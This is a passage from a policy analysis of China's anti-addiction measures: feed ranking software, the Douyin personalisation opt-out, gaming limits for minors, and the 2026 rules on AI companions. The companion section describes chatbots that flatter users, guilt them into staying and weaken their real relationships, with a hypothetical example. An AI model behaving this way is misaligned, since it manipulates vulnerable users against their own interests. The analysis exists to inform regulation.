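After the campaign ended, total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six more weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Two checks suggest that the campaign, rather than a fault in the experiment, caused the increase. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no change, and neither did livestream viewing, which the video feed's ranking software does not control.

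### How the feed learned from it

Luo and colleagues think the recommendation software learned something about its users from how they responded to the clips. Suppose the woman with the soap operas is still watching at 1:30 a.m. The scores below are invented.

1. The software keeps a numerical profile of her tastes, which rates her interest in celebrities as low. A celebrity clip scores 40 for her and needs 50 to reach her screen, so she never sees one.
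2. Since she never sees one, she never gives the software any evidence that the profile is wrong. Luo and colleagues call this the "inaction zone", in which ordinary use produces too little new information to change the recommendations.
3. The campaign adds 15 points, so the reminder scores 55 and appears.
4. She likes the actor, watches to the end and keeps scrolling. The software counts a finished video, as it would for any other clip, even though the message was to go to bed.
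5. The bonus ends, but her response stays in the data. At the next update, the software raises its estimate of her interest in celebrities and in whatever celebrity fans tend to watch.
6. Her feed now suits her better, so she stays longer the next night.

The feeds changed in roughly this way. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up about 4.07% of recommendations in the treatment group and 3.92% in the control group. Anime and sport also gained share, while current affairs, music and books lost it. These shifts are small, but categories that had appeared more often alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain more.

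After the clips, users became more likely to watch recommendations of nearly every kind, which Luo and colleagues attribute to better matching. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been mainly in celebrity-related recommendations. Luo and colleagues accept that they can't rule out advertising altogether.

Other evidence for the learning explanation is weaker. If the software were learning, it should learn most about people whose interest in celebrities it had only partly detected. The celebrity share of the feed did rise most for users in the middle of the range, but the differences between the groups are tiny and not statistically significant. A simpler possible explanation is that the platform already showed more games and anime late at night, so people who stayed up later saw more of them without the software having learned anything. Luo and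 colleagues could not look inside the software, and the platform did not tell them the size of the bonus.

The main result holds whatever the explanation, because the platform assigned users at random. It also shows that a regulator learns little from a count of reminders. This platform could have truthfully reported that its reminder reached almost one in five users in the treatment group.

A plain notice that pauses the video might work better than a celebrity clip, because it gives the ranking software much less to learn from. Hongguo's reminders are closer to the celebrity clips. Whether they backfire may depend on whether the software counts a viewer's response as interest in the drama.

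Limits that people set for themselves have worked better, at least in the United States. The Hamilton Project, an American economic policy programme, describes an experiment in which such a limit reduced social media use. Participants reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using an app for longer than they intended, and said they would pay to keep the feature. But the participants had agreed to try it, and no one has reported results from a comparable trial on a Chinese video app.

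### Finding the switch

The opt-out that Article 17 requires changes the feed itself, but a viewer has to find it first. php.cn's *How to set up and cancel Douyin personalized recommendations* (2024) describes a path of five taps: "Me", the three-line menu, "Settings", "Privacy Settings", and the switch that turns off personalised recommendation. php.cn is a how-to site and the menus may have changed since, so the path is only a rough guide.

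Alibaba's map app, Amap, describes the route to its opt-out switch in *高德算法原理说明*, the notice that explains its algorithms. This route also takes five taps, and it goes through a menu called "About Amap", where few people would think to look for a privacy setting. Users who can't find the switch can contact customer service. Amap at least publishes the route, but its offer of help suggests that it doesn't expect people to find the switch easily.

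In 2022 an IT professional looked for the opt-out switches in several major apps and needed a fair amount of time to find them. In a commentary that CSIS translated, the writer argued that a function most people can't find might as well not exist.

Chinese platforms don't appear to publish how many people have switched personalisation off. It is also unclear whether the setting on Douyin lasts or ever resets itself. Resetting is a real problem elsewhere. According to the forum post *recommender systems need the tobacco treatment*, TikTok users who choose the feed of accounts they follow have to choose it again each time they open the app. (TikTok's EU users can also turn personalisation off entirely.)

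People who turn personalisation off may not like the result. php.cn warns that the content becomes random and irrelevant. Douyin users experienced something similar on 31 August and 1 September 2026, when the app's recommendations stopped matching their interests. National Business Daily's *抖音推荐算法突然大面积错乱* (2026) reports that a complaint about how bad the feed looked topped Weibo's trending list and drew 550 million views. Some users joked that their accounts must have been stolen. Others admitted that they normally complained about repetitive videos and information cocoons, but didn't want to escape a cocoon this way.

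The outage was more disruptive than opting out. People hadn't chosen it, the "not interested" button didn't help, and there were reports of blank search pages and messages that failed to send. There are no figures on whether anyone watched less. Still, the complaints suggest why a person who wants to spend less time on Douyin might turn personalisation off and then turn it back on within days.

### What happens when researchers turn it off

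A team that includes the Peking University economists Yu Gao and Juanjuan Meng has run the most relevant trials. The first was registered as *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), with 75 people in each of three groups, drawn from the general population and from universities. For four weeks, from 31 May to 26 June 2022, a computer's random assignment determined whether people logged out of their Douyin accounts, stopped using Douyin, or, as a control, carried on as normal.

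*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* appears to report the results of this trial. The group without personalisation used Douyin significantly less than the control group after the four weeks ended. They also reported working or studying more efficiently and had a more negative attitude to the app. People who had given up Douyin altogether went back to using it about as much as the control group, and their mental health was worse. The researchers found no change in cognitive ability or political polarisation in either group. They give the direction of the effects but not their size.

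It's encouraging that the group that spent a month with a duller feed kept using Douyin less after the incentives ended. Stale feeds probably don't explain this, because the people who gave up Douyin also supplied no new data for a month, and they went back to their old habits. The duller feed may have changed how people felt about the app in a way that a month away from it did not.

The trial had only 75 people per group, so its results shouldn't carry much weight. A trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, which is large for this kind of outcome, so its findings of no change are weak evidence that nothing changed. Gao also registered the trial in late July, after the four weeks had ended. Registration lets readers check that researchers chose their outcomes before seeing the data, and registering late weakens that check.

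The treatment also differed from the legal opt-out, because participants logged out and could still use Douyin as guests. Guests presumably lose access to their messages and the list of accounts they follow, so some of the drop in use may have come from losing these features rather than the algorithm. Guests may also still get some personalisation. On TikTok, test accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) received a personalised feed soon after searching for a topic and watching 25 videos. If Douyin adapts as quickly to a guest's viewing, the treatment removed less personalisation than it seems to.

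In *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, Gong, Li and Zhang (2025) tested the opt-out by asking students at Chinese universities to turn off recommendations on their short-video apps. About 300 took part in a laboratory experiment, where they browsed for a fixed time and then answered questions about money. About 200 took part in a four-week field experiment at two universities, with a third assigned to turn recommendations off. The main outcome was patience, which researchers measure by asking people to divide money between an earlier and a later date, with a bonus for waiting.

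Students became more patient with recommendations off, but the change came from the men, and the women's answers didn't change significantly. Gong and colleagues attribute this to what men watch, particularly their preference for highly stimulating content. In the talk abstract *The impact of algorithmic recommendation on patience*, Li explains why the effect was hard to predict. A feed that supplies videos instantly might make people less patient because they no longer have to search, but it might also put them in a good mood, which tends to make people more patient.

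In their registration, Gong and colleagues don't give the size of the effect or say whether the students watched less. They registered the study in May 2025, two years after it ended. A difference between men and women can also appear by chance when researchers divide a sample in several ways, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

### Trials without results

Three larger trials could answer some of these questions, but the trial registry lists no results for any of them. Gao (2025), in *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, planned to repeat the logging-out trial with 750 people, 250 in each group, from 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025. Under the analysis plan, *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* by Gao, Gao and colleagues, a program would check participants' online status on Douyin eight times a day, and participants would upload weekly screenshots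 of their time on each app. Those who followed the rules would earn an extra 10 yuan a week, or 40 yuan (about 6 US dollars) over the whole trial.

In *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) planned a second trial to test whether information alone would persuade people to use the real opt-out. They would recruit 1,200 Douyin users and divide them into three groups of 400. One group would read that switching personalisation off can reduce overuse, and another that it can broaden users' sources of information. A week later the two groups would swap messages. The control group would read unrelated text of the same length. Participants would upload screenshots of the setting, so the researchers would not have to rely on self-reports.

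Gao and colleagues calculated that their trial could detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in the share of people who switch off personalisation. This assumes that about half of all users might do so, which is the most cautious assumption. If only about 5% did, the trial could detect a difference of four or five points. They expected some people to turn personalisation back on, and planned another survey four weeks after the trial ended to see how long people kept it off.

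In the third trial, Gong and colleagues (*The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation*, 2025) planned to recruit about 900 undergraduates for the four weeks before their exams in late 2025. One group would have recommendations turned off, one would have a compulsory time limit, one would have both, and one would have neither. This design is the most useful of the three for a regulator because it would show whether the choice of videos or the number of hours does more harm. They also planned to use university records of grades and attendance, which are harder to bias than students' own reports.

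### How much viewing an opt-out can cut

Without an opt-out rate from the platforms, nobody can measure the effect of Article 17 on viewing. But the arithmetic is simple:

change in total viewing = share of users who opt out × change in viewing for each of them

The sleep reminder illustrates the formula. The bonus put a clip in front of an extra 16.22% of users, who each spent 13.51% more time in the app, and multiplying the two gives about 2.2%, the rise for the whole group. (The match is no surprise, since Luo and colleagues derived the individual effect from the group's.)

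Both numbers for the opt-out have to be assumptions. Luo and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook in which changes much more drastic than the opt-out, such as deactivating the account or switching to a chronological feed, cut use and engagement by roughly 20% to 50%. The table uses that range.

| Share of users who opt out (assumed) | Fall in total viewing if each watches 20% less | Fall in total viewing if each watches 50% less |
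|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 30% | 6% | 15% |

If 1% of users opt out and watch 20% less, average viewing falls by 13 seconds a day on a platform where people spend 1.8 hours daily. Between 4% and 11% of users would have to opt out to cancel the extra viewing that the sleep reminder caused during its campaign.

Even these figures probably overstate the effect. Douyin's opt-out leaves autoplay and endless scrolling in place, so 50% looks too high for it. The formula also treats everyone who opts out as an average viewer. If the people who opt out are light users who watch half as much as the average, every figure in the table halves. If heavy users opt out, the effect grows, but they also give up the most by doing so.

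The nudge trial shows that a regulator might have some influence through messages to users. On these assumptions, a message that persuaded an extra 10% of users to switch off and stay off would cut their group's total viewing by 2% to 5%. That reduction is modest, but messages cost very little to send.

### Paid volunteers and other apps

The trials can't supply the missing numbers, partly because researchers paid people to take part. In the repeat trial, participants lost 10 yuan for each week they logged back in. An ordinary user loses nothing by turning personalisation back on, and immediately gets better videos. A paid trial can therefore show how a plainer feed affects people who stay with it, but not how many would stay with it without being paid.

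It's also hard to tell whether people who opt out on their own would respond more strongly than paid volunteers. People who opt out because they are desperate to watch less might cut back a lot, while those who dislike being profiled might watch as much as before. Volunteers who sign up through a survey site and let researchers monitor their accounts are probably not typical of either group.

Most of the reported results also concern a single platform, and people who spend less time there may spend more on another. *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* reports that after heavy users took up TikTok, their total screen time rose by 221 minutes a week, while their use of other social media and gaming apps fell. If this works in reverse, people who leave Douyin would spend some of that time on games or other social media, and the fall in Douyin use would overstate the fall in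 screen time.

The repeat of the Douyin trial and the student trial both collect data on other apps, which should help, but they would still miss viewing on a television or a borrowed phone. None of these measures shows whether people wanted to watch for as long as they did, a question Luo and colleagues also leave open. Some people who stayed up later because of the reminder may have enjoyed the extra hour.

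### An opt-out as a right

Supporters of the opt-out can reply that total viewing time is the wrong test. The right to decline direct marketing is worth having even though most people never use it. Someone may object to a company profiling her tastes even if the profiling doesn't make her watch more. A small average effect can also hide a large benefit to a few people. If one viewer in a hundred uses the switch to cut her viewing from five hours a day to two, the average falls by only about two minutes a day.

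The switch also helps researchers. Luo and colleagues needed a platform's cooperation to study its ranking software, whereas Gong and colleagues only had to ask students to change a setting. Any university can use the switch in the same way to compare people with and without personalisation. For a regulator with little independent evidence about feeds, this kind of research may be more useful than the switch's direct effect on viewing.

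This is a good reason to keep the opt-out, but it doesn't make the opt-out a remedy for addiction. When the switch is five taps away and people complain about the alternative feed, a company makes a weak argument if it cites the switch as proof that anyone who watches too much has chosen to.

The 2022 commentary proposed reversing the default, so that apps would need a user's express permission before personalising anything. In the formula, people who never gave permission would then count as having opted out, without having to find the setting in a menu. If 80% agreed, the other 20% would cut total viewing by 4% to 10% under the table's assumptions. But the reaction to Douyin's outage suggests that many people would agree quickly, and the commentary's author expected companies to press them to do so.

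## Do time limits for minors work?

An adult who finds an unpersonalised feed dull can switch personalisation back on within seconds, but a 15-year-old in China cannot opt out of the limits on online gaming. On an ordinary Tuesday the law allows her no playing time, and game companies must keep her out. These limits are the strictest and most exact of China's anti-addiction rules, so they are the best test of whether a government can reduce the time people spend on something by capping the hours.

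### From 90 minutes a day to three hours a week

The National Press and Publication Administration, the agency that approves games for release, set limits for under-18s in November 2019 and tightened them in September 2021.

| | 2019 rule | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 90 minutes a day | None |
| Friday to Sunday | 90 minutes a day | 8 to 9 p.m. |
| Public holidays | 3 hours a day | 8 to 9 p.m. |
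| Most a minor can play in a week without holidays | 10.5 hours | 3 hours |

The 2019 rule also barred minors from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. The 2021 limits still applied in summer 2026, when the game company NetEase published a calendar that gave minors at most 27 hours of play over the holiday, according to 宁夏网络广播电视台's *一整个暑假最多玩27小时，网易游戏发布暑期未成年人游戏限玩日历* (2026). That is one hour for each Friday, Saturday and Sunday in July and August.

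The limits depend on the company knowing who is playing. According to the economist Zhejian Wang's *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, a player registers with a real name and an identity number, which the company checks against a national database. If the player is under 18, she can log in only during the permitted hour, and the server logs her out when it ends. Guest accounts give only limited access. The rules cover online games on phones, computers and consoles, but not offline games.

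Some companies also ask for a face scan, because a child can enter a parent's number. In July 2026 Tencent, China's largest game company, added voice and age recognition and software that grades each player's risk from their behaviour, according to TMTPost's *腾讯游戏发布暑期未保行动* (2026).

Short video has looser limits. Its main safeguard is minor mode, a version of an app or device for under-18s that limits time, content and spending, and that a parent normally has to turn on. In September 2021 Douyin began placing users it knew to be under 14 in such a mode, with 40 minutes a day. In August 2023 the CAC had only drafted wider limits on phones, including two hours a day for 16- to 18-year-olds and an internet block from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., though PocketGamer.biz's *China's game restrictions aren't working* described them that month as already in force.

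### Seven billion hours of play, and no ages

The largest study of the gaming limits, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), found no drop in heavy play. It used logs from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The logs cover about seven billion hours of play on 2.4 billion player profiles in mainland China, from 11 weeks before the 2019 rule to 11 weeks after it. The study classed a profile as heavy in any week with more than four hours of play a day on six days.

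The share of heavy players rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, and average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance to treat only a doubling of the odds of heavy play as meaningful, but the odds rose by a factor of 1.14. Play rose more in Belgium, Poland and Sweden over the same weeks, so the Chinese increase is not evidence that the rule backfired. In a similar comparison around September 2021, average play also rose, from 1.29 to 1.51 hours.

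The Unity logs don't include players' ages. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2020. If their share in Unity's data was similar, they contributed about six minutes to the weekly average of 98 minutes. Even if every minor had stopped playing, an ordinary rise in adult play would have hidden the drop.

The definition of heavy play also fits the rule poorly. A boy who cut his gaming from three hours a day to 90 minutes, as the law required, would not have counted as a heavy player before or after. Unity's data come mostly from small developers, who may be less able than Tencent to check identities. Some minors may have moved to those developers' games when the big companies shut them out.

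Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate minors from adults, but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their data support the narrower conclusion that the limits did not visibly reduce gaming across this part of the market.

### Studies of minors after 2021

Surveys that record age suggest the opposite. Zhejian Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* (2026) uses a national household survey to compare 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the 2021 rule covered, with 18- and 19-year-olds, whom it did not. It subtracts the change in the young adults' habits between 2020 and 2022 from the change in the minors' habits, to remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

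Wang's longer working paper estimates that the limits cut high-school students' internet use by 56 minutes a day, or about 21%. The share who played any games fell by about 10 percentage points, from 58%. The share who played daily fell by 8 or 9 points, from 24%, but that estimate is only borderline statistically significant. Across all 16- to 19-year-olds, including those who had left school, the fall in gaming was not significant.

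The 56-minute drop is larger than the rule alone can easily explain. Wang estimates that a typical high-school student played about 1.23 hours a day before the rule, which then allowed an average of 0.43, so perfect compliance would have cut play by about 48 minutes. The students reported their own use, and both survey rounds took place during the pandemic, so some of the drop may have other causes. The comparison could also understate the rule's effect. At boarding schools, 18-year-olds also cut back on daily gaming, perhaps because their younger friends could no longer join them, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

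The students don't seem to have put the time to better use. Wang found no clear rise in study time, no improvement in grades or physical health, and signs of slightly worse mental well-being. Mock exam results for 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou showed no robust effect either. On this evidence, the rule reduced gaming without producing the physical and mental health benefits the agency had used to justify it.

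Younger pupils also report playing less. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 pupils with an average age of about 11. The pupils reported that their daily play had fallen from 60 minutes to about 44, and 93.6% counted as complying with the rule.

Those two figures are hard to reconcile. An average of 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, and the rule allows three. Part of the difference may be offline play, which the rule doesn't cover but the pupils may have counted. But in the team's earlier study, compliance meant only that a pupil had not admitted to renting an account or using a relative's identity. If the later study used the same definition, a child could count as compliant while playing on an adult's account that was already logged in.

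### How children get round the limits

The earlier study, *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2024), covered 430 pupils who had played for at least two hours a day. Three months after the 2021 rule, the researchers asked them what they did when they wanted to play and the game shut them out, and let them choose several answers.

| What pupils did | Share |
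|---|---|
| Watched short videos | 59% |
| Watched anime or TV series | 51% |
| Played sports | 36% |
| Played other games without limits | 23% |
| Watched livestreams of games | 20% |
| Used a family member's identity | 14% |
| Rented an account | 3% |

Teachers gave pupils the questionnaire, so pupils may have been reluctant to admit to breaking the rule. In other surveys that Wang cites, about a third of minors used a parent's account. In the 2024 study, about 21% of rural pupils admitted to a workaround, compared with 11% of urban pupils.

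Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, objects that the study ignored the 2019 rule. Pupils who played online for two hours a day before September 2021 were normally already over that rule's 90-minute limit, so those in the study had already found a way round it and don't represent children in general well. The researchers found hundreds of such pupils through teachers they knew, which also shows how easily children could evade the 2019 checks.

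Family size seems to matter as well. In Wang's working paper, internet use fell by about 89 minutes a day among students from households of four people or fewer, and did not change significantly in larger ones. Wang suggests that smaller households may supervise children more closely or have fewer adult accounts for them to borrow. The second explanation fits what the other studies found, but the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

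Revenue from iPhone apps gives a rough check that doesn't rely on anyone's honesty. After the 2021 rule, revenue from games rated 9+ fell by about 12% relative to other apps, while revenue from book apps rose by 23%. The rating describes a game's content, not its players, and the revenue figures are estimates, but the pattern is what one would expect if some children stopped playing.

*Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) draws firmer conclusions than its design allows. The study followed 459 rural adolescents for a year from September 2021. Among those who scored as addicted to smartphones at the start, weekly play fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours, and the average addiction score dropped below the cut-off. But the study had no comparison group that the rule did not cover. People selected for an extreme score also tend to score closer to average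 the next time, even without an intervention, and the other adolescents' scores barely changed.

### Why official figures look better

In November 2022 a government-run industry committee declared that minors' gaming addiction had been "basically resolved". It based this on a finding that more than 75% of young gamers played for less than three hours a week, according to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022). The share was 71% in the committee's 2025 report, according to the magazine Banyuetan's *游戏防沉迷进入“家庭攻坚”阶段* (2025). The article presented four years above 70% as a clear success.

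This is less impressive given that the share was already about 68% in 2021. Four years later, the strictest gaming limits in the world had raised it by three percentage points. Three hours is the legal maximum in an ordinary week. If 29% of young gamers exceed it, either they play a lot of offline games or many of them are getting round the checks.

Company figures have a different weakness. They cover accounts registered to minors, and a company can't always tell when a minor is using someone else's account. Suppose 100 teenagers each play ten hours a week, which the 2019 rule allowed. When the 2021 rule takes effect, 80 of them drop to three hours on their own accounts, and the other 20 borrow a parent's account and play as before. Suppose also that minors initially account for 6.4% of all play, as at Tencent in 2020, and that adults' habits don't change.

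| What someone measures | Hours before | Hours after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play on minors' accounts | 1,000 | 240 | −76% |
| Play by minors | 1,000 | 440 | −56% |
| Play on all accounts | 15,625 | 15,065 | −3.6% |

The company can truthfully report that minors' play has fallen by three-quarters. A researcher with logs from every account but no ages would find a drop of 3.6%, smaller than the 7% rise in average play in the Unity data after the 2019 rule. Minors' play actually fell by a little over half, but neither the company nor the researcher could measure that without finding out who was using each phone.

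### From games to short video

The 2025 industry report says that games now take up less than 20% of minors' online leisure time and that their attention is shifting to video and social platforms. The committee has an interest in drawing attention to another industry, but parents describe the same thing. In China Youth Daily's *调查显示短视频和网游成中小学生暑期消时“两件套”* (2026), a survey of 1,335 parents, 62.3% said their children spent time on short videos during the summer holiday and 54.8% mentioned online games. More than half said their children were online for over two hours a day. One mother in Shenzhen said her eight-year-old had more or less stopped playing games and now mainly watched short videos.

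It is less clear that the gaming limits caused the rise in minors' short-video viewing. Zhou and colleagues concluded in 2024 that they had, but the study asked pupils only what they did when a game was unavailable, and had no measure of viewing before the rule. Wang found no significant change in short-video use, but that survey recorded only whether students watched and whether they watched daily, so it would have missed a student who went from 20 minutes a day to an hour. Total internet use fell, so video probably replaced only some of the lost gaming. Short video was also growing quickly among adults, who were not subject to the limits.

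Many minors still find it hard to stop watching short videos despite the limits. In a survey that officials released in September 2026, 64.2% of minors who use the internet said they found it hard to stop once they had started, according to 快科技's *互联网普及率98.3%！中国未成年网民规模已达1.98亿* (2026). Meanwhile, 未来网's *AI场景治理成新课题！这份报告勾勒未成年人网络保护图景* (2026) reports that Beijing Normal University researchers' ratings of how well platforms protect minors rose every year, from 54.86 points in 2021 to 68.69 in 2025. The researchers based the ratings on user agreements, privacy policies and the functions that platforms offer, so a platform can gain points for a minor mode that hardly any family uses.

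### The campaign of July 2026

On 20 July 2026 the CAC launched a four-month, two-stage campaign to protect minors online. The first stage, over the summer, covered content and fraud. According to China.com.cn's *中央网信办部署开展“清朗·未成年人网络保护”专项行动* (2026), its targets included violent AI-made versions of classic cartoons, videos that encourage dangerous stunts, and people who trick children into sending private photographs.

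In the second stage, officials were to check whether platforms verify identity when someone enters or leaves minor mode, and whether the mode contains features such as tipping and voting that could hook children. They also repeated the ban on algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending. The notice sets no viewing-time figure that platforms must meet.

The four-month campaign ended in November. One news search found notices of the launch but no results, so it isn't known how many minor modes failed the check. Figures may still be published, but earlier campaigns suggest they will count deleted videos and closed accounts.

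In the first stage of the campaign, the CAC told officials to look for merchants who supply AI face-swapping tools and teach minors to beat face checks, as China Daily's *Nationwide campaign launched to bolster online protection of minors* (2026) also reports. Five years after the strict gaming limits began, there was enough demand for ways around them to support a trade.

### The cost of knowing who is a child

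To enforce a time limit for children, a company has to identify adults too, since it can't otherwise tell who is a child. By Tencent's 2020 figure, adults account for about 94% of play, and they must give their names and identity numbers so that the company can restrict the other 6%. Each workaround then gives companies a reason to collect more sensitive data. They responded to borrowed identity numbers by scanning faces, which people can't change after a leak as they can a password. Tencent now also uses voices and patterns of play.

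Applying the same limits to short video would extend these checks to people who only want to watch. To keep children from avoiding the limits by watching as guests, Douyin would have to end guest viewing for everyone, or at least cut guests off after a few minutes. The Chinese state also polices opinion online, and it could use a record of what each identified person watches for purposes other than protecting children.

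Officials are nonetheless moving in this direction. The proposals that accompanied the September 2026 survey include identity checks in all settings, software that detects unusual use by minors, and a cross-platform system that alerts parents. These measures would probably catch more children using their own accounts. They would do less to stop a child whose grandparent unlocks the phone, passes the face scan and hands it over. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 45% of the adolescents who scored as addicted to smartphones did not own one.

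## What happens when the approach is extended to AI companions?

A child can also use a borrowed phone to talk to an AI companion, a chatbot that plays a character, remembers earlier conversations and offers friendship, comfort or romance. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. The Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services (the 2026 Companion Measures), which the CAC issued with four other agencies, have applied to companions since 15 July 2026. They reuse most of the tools China had already tried on feeds and games, including filing, self-assessment, reminders and a minor mode. They also ban some of the emotional methods that could keep a person attached to a chatbot.

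### Why a conversation is harder to oversee than a feed

Moderators can screen a feed's clips in advance, and an inspector can watch the same clips later. But an AI companion writes new messages for each user, in a chat no other user sees, and draws on what that user has told it before.

Suppose the woman with the soap operas opens a companion app at midnight and mentions that her sister hasn't called. The character responds kindly. A week later it brings up the sister and says that some people don't know how lucky they are. When the woman says goodnight, it asks her to stay a little longer. A moderator would probably pass each of these messages, but after three months she may have stopped calling her sister.

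In *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), the legal scholar Chen Zihan argues that regulators of AI companions have to examine how a provider designs the interaction and what the provider is trying to achieve. Content rules apply to finished items that officials can block, delete or label, whereas a companion can do harm through many mild and lawful conversations.

Providers have commercial reasons to make an AI companion hard to leave. Dong and Wang, of Xiamen University, write in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) that companies deliberately tune the software towards replies that suit a user's opinions and tastes, because people then talk for longer. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University cites foreign research finding that some chatbots make users feel guilty when they try to end a chat, which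 prolongs the conversation.

Overseeing AI companions also intrudes more on users' privacy than overseeing a feed. To prove manipulation, an official would need the conversation itself, which may be the most private record the user has.

### What the Measures require

The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 2 covers AI services for the public in mainland China that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that provide sustained emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools unless they involve such interaction. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), Duan and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, identify "sustained" as the key word. The rules cover long-term companionship but not a single chat with a customer-service bot.

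Article 8 begins with familiar bans on content that threatens the state, spreads pornography or encourages self-harm. Two later items are aimed at companions. Providers may not excessively flatter users and induce emotional dependence or addiction, damaging their real relationships, or use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Going by the Chinese wording in Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), the flattery ban seems to apply only when harm results, so an official might have to show that a user's relationships had suffered, which is hard to prove from chat logs. Article 10 avoids this problem by barring providers from making dependence, control of users' minds or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service, but enforcing it requires evidence of what the provider intended.

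Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any other companion service. Providers must take effective measures to identify minors and switch them to a minor mode, in which parents can receive risk alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

Under Article 18, providers must make clear to users that they are talking to AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Some English summaries, including Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), link the two-hour reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but Article 18 applies it to everyone. Someone who talks to a companion for 100 minutes four times a day would never see it. Providers may also deliver the reminder in the dialogue, so it could come from the character. The celebrity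 clips in the sleep-reminder experiment were also friendly, and people who got them stayed up later.

Article 19 is easier to check. Users must be able to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, and the provider must then stop promptly and not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. An inspector can test this in a minute by trying to leave.

When a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly indicates self-harm or suicide, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companies therefore have to ask for a contact when people register.

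A provider must assess its own service and send a report to the provincial office of the CAC in several situations, including when it launches a companion or adds companion features, and when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. Latham & Watkins reads this as requiring an assessment before launch. App stores must check the assessment and the algorithm filing, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules, so in practice most providers have little choice but to comply.

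Where no other law sets a penalty, officials start with a warning and can make the provider stop registering new users. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The range is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the breach harms someone's life or health.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC published draft rules on 27 December 2025 and the final text on 10 April 2026. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates the draft in full.

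| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, with a list of exclusions |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Older people | No simulating a user's relatives | Guidance and risk warnings; the ban is gone |
| Suicide or self-harm | A human operator takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
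| Dependence | Providers must assess users' emotions and degree of dependence | Providers must be able to warn of overdependence, and must remind users they find to be dependent |
| After two hours | A reminder to pause | A reminder to watch the time, every two hours |
| Training models on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
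| Fines | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Most of the changes made the rules easier to follow. Human takeover would have required staff on call at all hours, and Geopolitechs reported that the original consent rule would have made chat data almost impossible to obtain for training. But the CAC made the rules on minors stricter.

The change on dependence matters most for oversight. The draft would have required companies to assess how dependent their users were, which would have produced figures that officials could ask for. In the final text, a provider has to remind users only when it finds signs of dependence, so a company that looks less carefully will have fewer reminders to give. Providers must also be able to give warnings, which limits this loophole, but the text doesn't specify how good the warnings must be.

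Geopolitechs also criticised a draft clause that let guardians have a minor's chat history deleted, and imagined a 16-year-old losing years of conversations with her only confidant. The final text dropped the clause, but she would still lose her confidant if it was a virtual boyfriend or sister.

### What the Measures repair, and what they keep

Officials can now learn how long people use a service, because Article 23 requires the assessment to cover duration of use, along with the number of users, their ages, training data, crisis handling and complaints. As far as the known fields show, the filing for a feed covers only the number of users. The test for who must do an assessment has also improved, because it depends on whether the service offers emotional interaction, not on whether it can sway public opinion.

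The Measures also give regulators a firmer basis for checking. The 2022 Provisions let the CAC assess algorithms but set no timetable. Under the Measures, provincial offices must review the reports in writing every year and verify them, and they can inspect a provider on site. Article 27 seems to limit these inspections to providers that have not done the assessment properly, so a company with a complete report may never be inspected.

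The provider still writes the report, as it does for a feed, and the Measures don't require anyone to publish it. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) notes that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, which can come up only indirectly, for example through the data on how long people use the companion. A report could therefore give average use as 90 minutes a day without discussing whether people were trying to stop.

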